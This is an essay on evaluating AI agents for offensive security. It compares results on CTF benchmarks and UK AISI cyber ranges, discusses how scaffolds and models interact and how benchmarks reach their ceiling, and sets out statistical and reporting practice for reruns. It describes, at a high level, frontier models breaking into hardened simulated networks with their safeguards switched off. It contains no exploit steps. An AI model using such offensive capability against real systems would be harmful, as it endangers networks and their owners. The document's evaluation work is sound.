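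A likely reason for the gap between the 54% and Codex's 79.8% is that Codex already handles files, scripts and long conversations well. Broken challenges can't account for it. PentestGPT V2 solved 91% of XBOW with Claude Opus 4.5, so at most nine or ten applications can have been unsolvable in Deng and colleagues' setup. The stripped-down agent is useful to PentestGPT V2's developers for measuring what each component adds, but it is little help in deciding whether someone with Codex needs those components.

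Some published systems have no plain agent to compare with. *AWE* (2026) reports 51.9% on XBOW with Claude Sonnet 4 and compares this with MAPTA's 76.9% with GPT-5. None of these studies ran Codex with Claude Sonnet 4. Deng and colleagues ran their five agents with both models, and the agents scored only 2.4 points higher on average with GPT-5. This suggests that the model accounts for little of the 25-point gap, although MAPTA's high reasoning effort may have widened it.

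### Agents whose advantage depends on the model

The calculations above assume that an agent's design adds roughly the same value with every model. Fan and colleagues' CyberEvolver experiment provides a check on this assumption, because they reran older agents with four newer open models. On NYU CTF Bench they compared D-CIPHER with the NYU baseline. On AutoPenBench, a set of 33 penetration-testing scenarios, they compared VulnBot with the single agent that came with the benchmark.

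| Benchmark | Agent | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Kimi-K2.5 | MiniMax-M2.5 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU CTF Bench | NYU baseline | 18.2% | 35.4% | 22.9% | 17.7% |
| | D-CIPHER | 26.6% | 42.2% | 27.6% | 20.8% |
| AutoPenBench | AutoPenBench agent | 36.4% | 42.4% | 27.3% | 27.3% |
| | VulnBot | 33.3% | 39.4% | 33.3% | 12.1% |

D-CIPHER beat the NYU baseline with every model, so its advantage isn't limited to one model. VulnBot beat the AutoPenBench agent only with MiniMax-M2.5. A paper that tested only one model could have concluded that VulnBot's division into roles helps (with MiniMax-M2.5) or does a lot of harm (with Qwen3-235B).

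VulnBot's differences with DeepSeek and Kimi (one task fewer each) and MiniMax (two more) are too small to interpret. Only the Qwen result, five tasks fewer, is much evidence of an interaction. The 30-step limit on single agents should have favored VulnBot, which makes its losses stronger evidence against it.

Tests outside security have found larger interactions between scaffold and model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared three scaffolds with five models on questions for general assistants. On the harder questions, changing only the scaffold shifted Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by up to 28 points. The study's preregistered prediction was that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but Opus, the strongest Claude model tested, gained the most from the structured scaffolds on those questions. A multi-agent design beat a simple loop for the Claude models but not for GPT-5.5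 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) likewise found that a difference between scaffolds measured on one coding model did not carry over to another.

In small tests, noise can also look like an interaction between model and scaffold. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Sonnet led Claude Haiku by one task out of 15 with each of three scaffolds and by three tasks with the fourth. The study presents this two-task difference as an interaction, but when it repeated one of Sonnet's runs with identical settings, the score also changed by two tasks.

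### Whether better models make agent design matter less

Deng and colleagues argue that better models are making older agent designs less valuable, because techniques such as summarizing long conversations or dividing work into roles made up for weaknesses that newer models no longer have. As evidence, they cite the scores of five agents on XBOW, which ranged from 27% to 39% with GPT-4o and from 40% to 49% with GPT-5. They describe this as a fall in relative spread from 44% to 22.5%.

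In percentage points, the spread only fell from 12 to 9. The lower relative figure with GPT-5 comes mostly from dividing by a higher score. Four of the five agents also ran with GPT-5.2 in thinking mode and scored between 50% and 61%, a spread of 11 points. These results are therefore weak evidence that the agents are converging.

Other developers' experience gives the argument some support. *Cochise* (2026) reports that simpler scaffolds with more capable models gradually replaced complex ones in its authors' penetration testing research. It also gives reasons to keep a scaffold that are unrelated to solve rates, such as logging every command and blocking dangerous ones.

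### Modular agents on 30 XBOW challenges

A modular design can make an agent more reliable without enabling it to solve anything new. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) selected 30 XBOW challenges and solved them all by hand as a reference. They then built three agents. The simplest was a single Executor. The next added an Evaluator, which scores each proposed command and can send it back for revision. The third also had a Planner, which explores the application first and writes a plan for the Executor and Evaluator.

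Changing the model had the largest effect. With three runs per challenge, the Executor solved 9 of the 30 challenges at least once with GPT-4.1 and 19 with GPT-5. The more elaborate agents also solved 19 with GPT-5, but more consistently and at lower cost.

| Agent with GPT-5 | Solved at least once | Solved in all three runs | Successes in 90 runs | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
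| Executor | 19 | 12 | 45 | $0.90 | 337 s |
| Executor and Evaluator | 19 | 14 | 50 | $0.64 | 799 s |
| Planner, Executor and Evaluator | 19 | 16 | 53 | $0.59 | 926 s |

The modular design raised the success rate on single attempts from 50.0% to 58.9%, but showed no benefit in the number of challenges solved at least once. Successful runs took about 11 steps with all three designs, so the cost savings came mainly from failed runs. The Executor tended to continue until it reached the 50-step limit, while the agent with a Planner stopped sooner. Eight extra successes on 30 challenges are modest evidence that the modular design is better, but the lower cost also supports that conclusion.

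The general-purpose agent Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.5, also solved 19 challenges. Bouchari and colleagues call this comparable to their own designs, but Claude Code had one run and the others had three. The best modular agent averaged 17.7 successes per run, so Claude Code did slightly better per run, at about twice the cost. Claude Code also used a different model, so this comparison can't separate the agent's effect from the model's. The study gives no results for the modular designs with GPT-4.1, which would have shown whether planning helps a weaker model more.

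Bouchari and colleagues suspected a fundamental limit in how language models reason about security because their strongest agents all solved 19 of the 30 challenges and failed on similar ones. The later XBOW experiment contradicts this. Codex with GPT-5.5 solved all but 5 of the 104 challenges at least once in two passes, so it must have solved at least 25 of these 30. The limit was in the models of the time, and a newer model largely removed it without any change to the agent's design.

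### How simple changes raised InterCode-CTF scores to 95%

The opposite danger is that an old agent can hide what a newer model can do, as an earlier case shows with InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school-level challenges. GPT-4 solved 40 in the original 2023 test. Google DeepMind later reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81, and EnIGMA solved 72 of 100 with its interactive tools.

Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, solved 81 of 85 challenges (95%) without interactive tools. They excluded 15 others, mostly because they needed internet resources that were no longer available. The original agent could take only 10 steps and see only its last five commands, with at most 500 characters of each output. Turtayev and colleagues let the model see its whole history, installed the tools it kept trying to use, and had it write out its reasoning before each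 command. Their final agent had 30 steps, a plan from o1-preview and five attempts per challenge.

With the original agent and one attempt, GPT-4 solved 40 of the 85 challenges (47%), while the newer GPT-4o solved 26 (31%). Rerunning only that baseline would have made GPT-4o look worse at hacking. With an agent that reasoned before each command, GPT-4o solved 83%. Extra attempts can't account for most of this improvement, because GPT-4o solved only 50% with the original agent and ten attempts.

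Turtayev and colleagues did not report GPT-4's score in the new agent, so one of the four agent-model scores is missing and the size of the interaction is unknown. They did test which changes mattered by undoing them one at a time. Removing the plan reduced the number of challenges solved by 3, and returning to 10 steps reduced it by 4. Among the scaffold changes, restoring the original way of reading commands from the model's replies caused the largest drop, 8 challenges.

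## Comparing papers published months apart and reporting a rerun

Papers on security agents often compare systems that ran many months apart. Over eight months in 2026, the best models went from occasionally breaking into a weakly defended practice network to breaking into a hardened one every time. Readers therefore have to work out how much of a new agent's lead comes from its newer model, and an author who reruns a baseline should publish enough detail for them to do so.

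### How quickly a security score ages

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, reports results on a much harder range. The two Astra models solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

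| | The Last Ones, April 2026 | Zero Energy, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | About 20 hosts, weakly defended | Separate corporate, management and research systems, hardened |
| Route in | A 32-step attack path built into the range | No deliberate route |
| Goal | Take over the whole network | Recover the password hash of the research domain's Administrator account |
| Defenders | None | Automated endpoint protection, with no human or AI responders |
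| Result | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the run counts for Zero Energy. Twelve successes out of 12 don't prove that a model always succeeds, since a model with a 78% chance of success per run would also succeed in all 12 about 5% of the time. The word "completed" also matters, because a run cut short by a server fault gives no information about the model, while one that ran out of time or money is a failure.

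A bigger token budget probably doesn't explain the change since April. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI limited runs on The Last Ones to 100 million tokens, and that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million.

Anyone comparing a later score with these results will also need the other test conditions. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards and tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. It also turned off a group of Windows protections that worked badly inside the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer ones. If AISI corrects the router before it tests another model, the old and new scores will come from different versions of Zero Energy.

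The software on the range dates from before September 2026. Later models may learn from their training data about flaws that vendors have fixed since then, which would gradually make an unchanged range easier for them. Updating the software would avoid this but make the range harder than it was for the Astra models.

An agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol might well have scored 0% on Zero Energy, so a new agent built on GPT-6 Astra could have beaten it by 100 percentage points regardless of the new agent's design.

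Scores can also go out of date while the model's name stays the same. AISI later tested a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, and *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that it solved the range in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier version. With so few attempts, two equally good versions would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). The newer version also solved an industrial range, Cooling Tower, that no earlier model had completed, so a real improvement is plausible. A results table that listed only "Claude Mythos Preview" could contain either score.

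### Benchmarks near their ceiling

A benchmark stops separating the best systems when they solve nearly all of it. AISI predicted in April that ranges without defenses would soon reach this point. It then spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and two models solved it the first time AISI tested them. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

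Other security tests have reached their ceiling too. OpenAI reports a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench. Noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model's release, adds that the model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The newer vulnerabilities may be harder, or some of the older ones may have been in the model's training data. Either way, a paper that reported only the 100% would not show how much room for improvement remained.

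Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%. On evading detection, they scored 52% and 51%. The evasion comparison is more informative because both models had plenty of room to score higher and still scored about the same. On network attacks, GPT-6 Astra could not have led by more than 6 points, however much better it was.

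On a small benchmark, the problem starts well below 100%. McNemar's test, which counts the tasks that only one of two agents solved, needs at least six such tasks to reach the usual 0.05 threshold, even if the new agent won them all:

5 wins, 0 losses: p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.063

6 wins, 0 losses: p = 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031

Once a baseline solves 35 of Cybench's 40 tasks, a new agent that solves all 40 can't show a statistically significant improvement in one pass. Repeated passes would help establish that the new agent is more reliable on those tasks, but they can't show how it would do on harder ones.

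XBOW has similarly become less useful for judging agent designs. Dhakal and colleagues consider a specialised agent's lead substantial if it beats a plain agent using the same model by more than 15 points. Their plain agent, Codex, averages 92.3% with GPT-5.5, so no design using that model can beat it by more than 7.7 points. XBOW is now too easy to measure how useful specialised designs are with GPT-5.5, so a small lead would not show that they have stopped being useful.

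Systems with equal solve rates can still differ in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

### What a six-month gap can hide

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon. This is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate for METR that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If two papers use the best models available at the time and appear t months apart, the expected growth between them is:

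growth = 2^(t / 3.6)

This is about 1.8 for a gap of three months, 2^1.67 or about 3.2 for six months, and about 10 for a year.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that evaluators fit a logistic curve predicting a model's chance of success from the time a task takes a human expert. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. How much a solve rate rises when the horizon grows depends on how long the benchmark's tasks are, so a horizon 3.2 times as long does not mean a solve rate 3.2 times as high.

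In this invented example, the odds of success equal the horizon divided by the task's length, and the horizon grows from 2 to 6.4 hours.

| Human time for the task | Success, 2-hour horizon | Success, 6.4-hour horizon | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80.0% | 92.8% | 12.8 |
| 4 hours | 33.3% | 61.5% | 28.2 |
| 40 hours | 4.8% | 13.8% | 9.0 |

The same growth adds 28 points on the four-hour tasks but only 9 on the longest ones. A benchmark such as Cybench, which has both very short and very long tasks, would combine large and small gains.

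METR's tasks are also largely software work, so models may be improving faster or more slowly at security. The estimate depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the expected growth over six months from 2.2-fold to 2.6-fold. METR noted that even the revised set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do.

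The 3.2-fold figure is therefore a good reason to distrust a comparison across a six-month gap, but researchers can't calculate what a rerun would have scored by multiplying the old baseline's solve rate by a growth factor.

### Reading a results table

Suppose a paper from December 2026 introduces an agent called Cedar and compares it with two older agents, Alder and Birch. The agents, models and numbers in this table are invented.

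| Agent | Model and release date | Score | Challenges | Attempts | Cap per attempt | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | M1, March 2025 | Copied | 200 | 5 | $3 | 40 (20.0%) |
| Birch | M1, March 2025 | Copied | 200 | 1 | $3 | 50 (25.0%) |
| Alder | M2, June 2026 | Rerun | 192 | 1 | $3 | 73 (38.0%) |
| Cedar | M2, June 2026 | New | 192 | 1 | $6 | 88 (45.8%) |

The paper's abstract announces that Cedar beats the best published system, Birch, by 20.8 points.

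Many papers give only the agent, the model's name and the percentage, so the reader must fill in the other columns from the text and appendices. The model's release date is more useful than the paper's publication date, because authors sometimes publish a year after their runs. M2 was released 15 months after M1, so Cedar's lead over Birch could come largely from the model.

The next step is to mark which scores the authors copied and which they measured. Cedar's developers copied both M1 scores, so those runs followed the rules of the original papers. They reran Alder with M2, and a reader should check whether they ran it as carefully as their own agent.

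Two papers rarely use exactly the same number of challenges and attempts, or the same budget. A mismatch weakens the comparison less when it favors the agent that solved fewer challenges. Alder had five attempts at each challenge with M1 and Birch had one, yet Birch solved 10 more challenges, so extra attempts can't explain its lead. With equal attempts, the lead might have been larger. Extra attempts or challenges can't explain Alder's improvement either, because it solved 33 more challenges with M2 than with M1 despite having four fewer attempts at each and eight fewer challenges.

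The spending cap is a bigger problem, because it favors Cedar. Suppose the developers published the result and cost of every attempt, and 8 of Cedar's successes cost more than $3. Counting those as failures gives the following comparison with Alder on M2:

| Cap applied to Cedar | Only Cedar solved | Only Alder solved | Cedar's lead | McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 27 | 12 | 15 | 0.025 |
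| $3 | 22 | 15 | 7 | 0.32 |

With equal budgets, more than half of Cedar's lead disappears, and chance could easily explain the rest. A new run at $3 would be better evidence.

Finally, the reader should check which rows share a model or an agent, because this determines which claims the table can support. Cedar with M2 scores 20.8 points higher than Birch with M1, which may be all that a customer choosing between the two needs to know. But because the two rows share neither a model nor an agent, the lead supports no claim stronger than "this system scores higher."

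Showing that one agent design is better than another requires testing both with the same model and a similar budget. Only the comparison of Cedar and Alder on M2 comes close to this, and its 7-challenge lead may be due to chance. To show that models have improved, the same agent has to be run with two models. Alder provides this comparison, and its gain is the best-supported result in the table, although some of the challenges may have been in M2's training data.

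At most, we can conclude that the newer model helped Alder a great deal and that Cedar may be slightly better than Alder. Running Birch with M2 would add the most information. Birch beat Alder when both used M1, so it might beat Cedar too.

Sometimes two papers have no row in common. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", while AISI found that the same model always broke into a hardened network. These results don't contradict each other, because "hardened" can describe very different defenses and the router fault made AISI's network easier to attack than its designers intended. Without a shared target, a reader can't tell whether the two groups would disagree about the model.

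### Reporting a rerun

An author who reruns a baseline should print the original score beside the new one, with the conditions of both. Replacing the original score would hide how much the baseline has changed. For the NYU CTF baseline, the comparison would look like this:

| | Original, 2024 | Rerun, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | "GPT-4", no snapshot given | claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022 |
| Attempts per challenge | Up to 5 | Not given |
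| Time or spending limit | 48 hours for the whole benchmark | Not given |
| Test for success | Agent submits the flag | Not given |
| Solved | 10 of 200 | 26 of 200 |

Filling in the three gaps would have taken the developers of D-CIPHER a few minutes.

The author should also give the dates of the runs, name any excluded challenges, provide a patch containing every repair, and put the results for each attempt in a separate file. If the author ran the old agent both as published and with a repaired parser or prompt, each version needs its own row. Otherwise, a reader might credit the model with an improvement that came from the repair.

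The checklist that Dhakal and colleagues propose covers most of this. It asks for:

- the exact model name, inference settings and access date
- the benchmark's version, excluded tasks and local repairs
- pass@1, the variation between repeated passes, and pass@2 where available
- time, tokens, tool calls, spending cap, and separate costs for successes and failures
- a plain coding agent run with the same model
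- enough transcripts to analyze the failures

The list leaves out the agent software version and the test for success, although the paper gives both. It also omits whether the model had its safeguards on, which can matter as much as the model's name for a security agent.

Conde and colleagues wrote their guidance mainly for people choosing a penetration-testing agent to use on real systems. They too ask for repeated runs, with the mean and standard deviation of each measure. They also recommend tracking results throughout a run instead of recording only the final cost and score. AISI's chart for The Last Ones similarly plots the average number of steps completed against tokens spent. AISI ran GPT-4o only up to 10 million tokens and Claude Mythos Preview up to 100 million, but readers can still use the chart to compare them at 10 million.

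The two sets of guidance differ most in what they count as success. On XBOW, an agent succeeds only if it recovers the flag. Conde and colleagues instead compare the vulnerabilities an agent reports with a list of known ones. A language model proposes matches, and an algorithm ensures that each known vulnerability counts only once. Realistic targets often contain unlisted vulnerabilities, so experts periodically review the unmatched reports and add any real vulnerabilities to the list.

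This means that a baseline's score can change without a rerun. Suppose a target has 20 known vulnerabilities and the old agent found 10 of them, or 50%. A new agent finds 10 of the 20 and reports 3 others that turn out to be real. The list now has 23 entries:

Old agent: 10 of 23 = 43%

New agent: 13 of 23 = 57%

An author who copied the old 50% would understate the new agent's lead. The revised list can also be unfair to the old agent if the experts reviewed only the new agent's unmatched reports, since the old agent may have found unlisted vulnerabilities too. The fair procedure is to review both agents' reports, score both against the same version of the list, and name that version in the paper. This costs far less than a rerun, but it requires the old agent's saved reports.

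### Withheld logs and withdrawn models

Full logs from security benchmarks can contain working exploits, which gives researchers a reason not to publish them. Dhakal and colleagues withheld theirs to avoid distributing a large collection of exploits, but they published a table with the result of each attempt and two transcripts with the flags removed.

Other researchers can't check from the table alone how often the model refused, how many commands failed because of formatting, or whether an agent found a solution online. Dhakal and colleagues acknowledge that their released data can't show every network address the agents tried to reach. Two transcripts are also very few for the failure analysis their own checklist calls for.

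Authors could reduce this problem without releasing exploits. They could publish the number of refusals, failed tool calls and outside network requests for every attempt. They could also give the full logs to reviewers or other research groups on request. Neither option would let every reader check the authors' classifications, but either would be better than two examples.

Even with complete logs, researchers need access to the model to rerun an evaluation. AISI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra come from a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so most researchers can't rerun them on the same system. The XBOW experiment used public models, but 10 of its 14 passes ran on GPT-5, whose snapshot OpenAI plans to shut down on December 11, 2026. After the shutdown, other groups can still reanalyze the 1,040 GPT-5 attempts, but they can't add a third pass through OpenAI's ordinary service.
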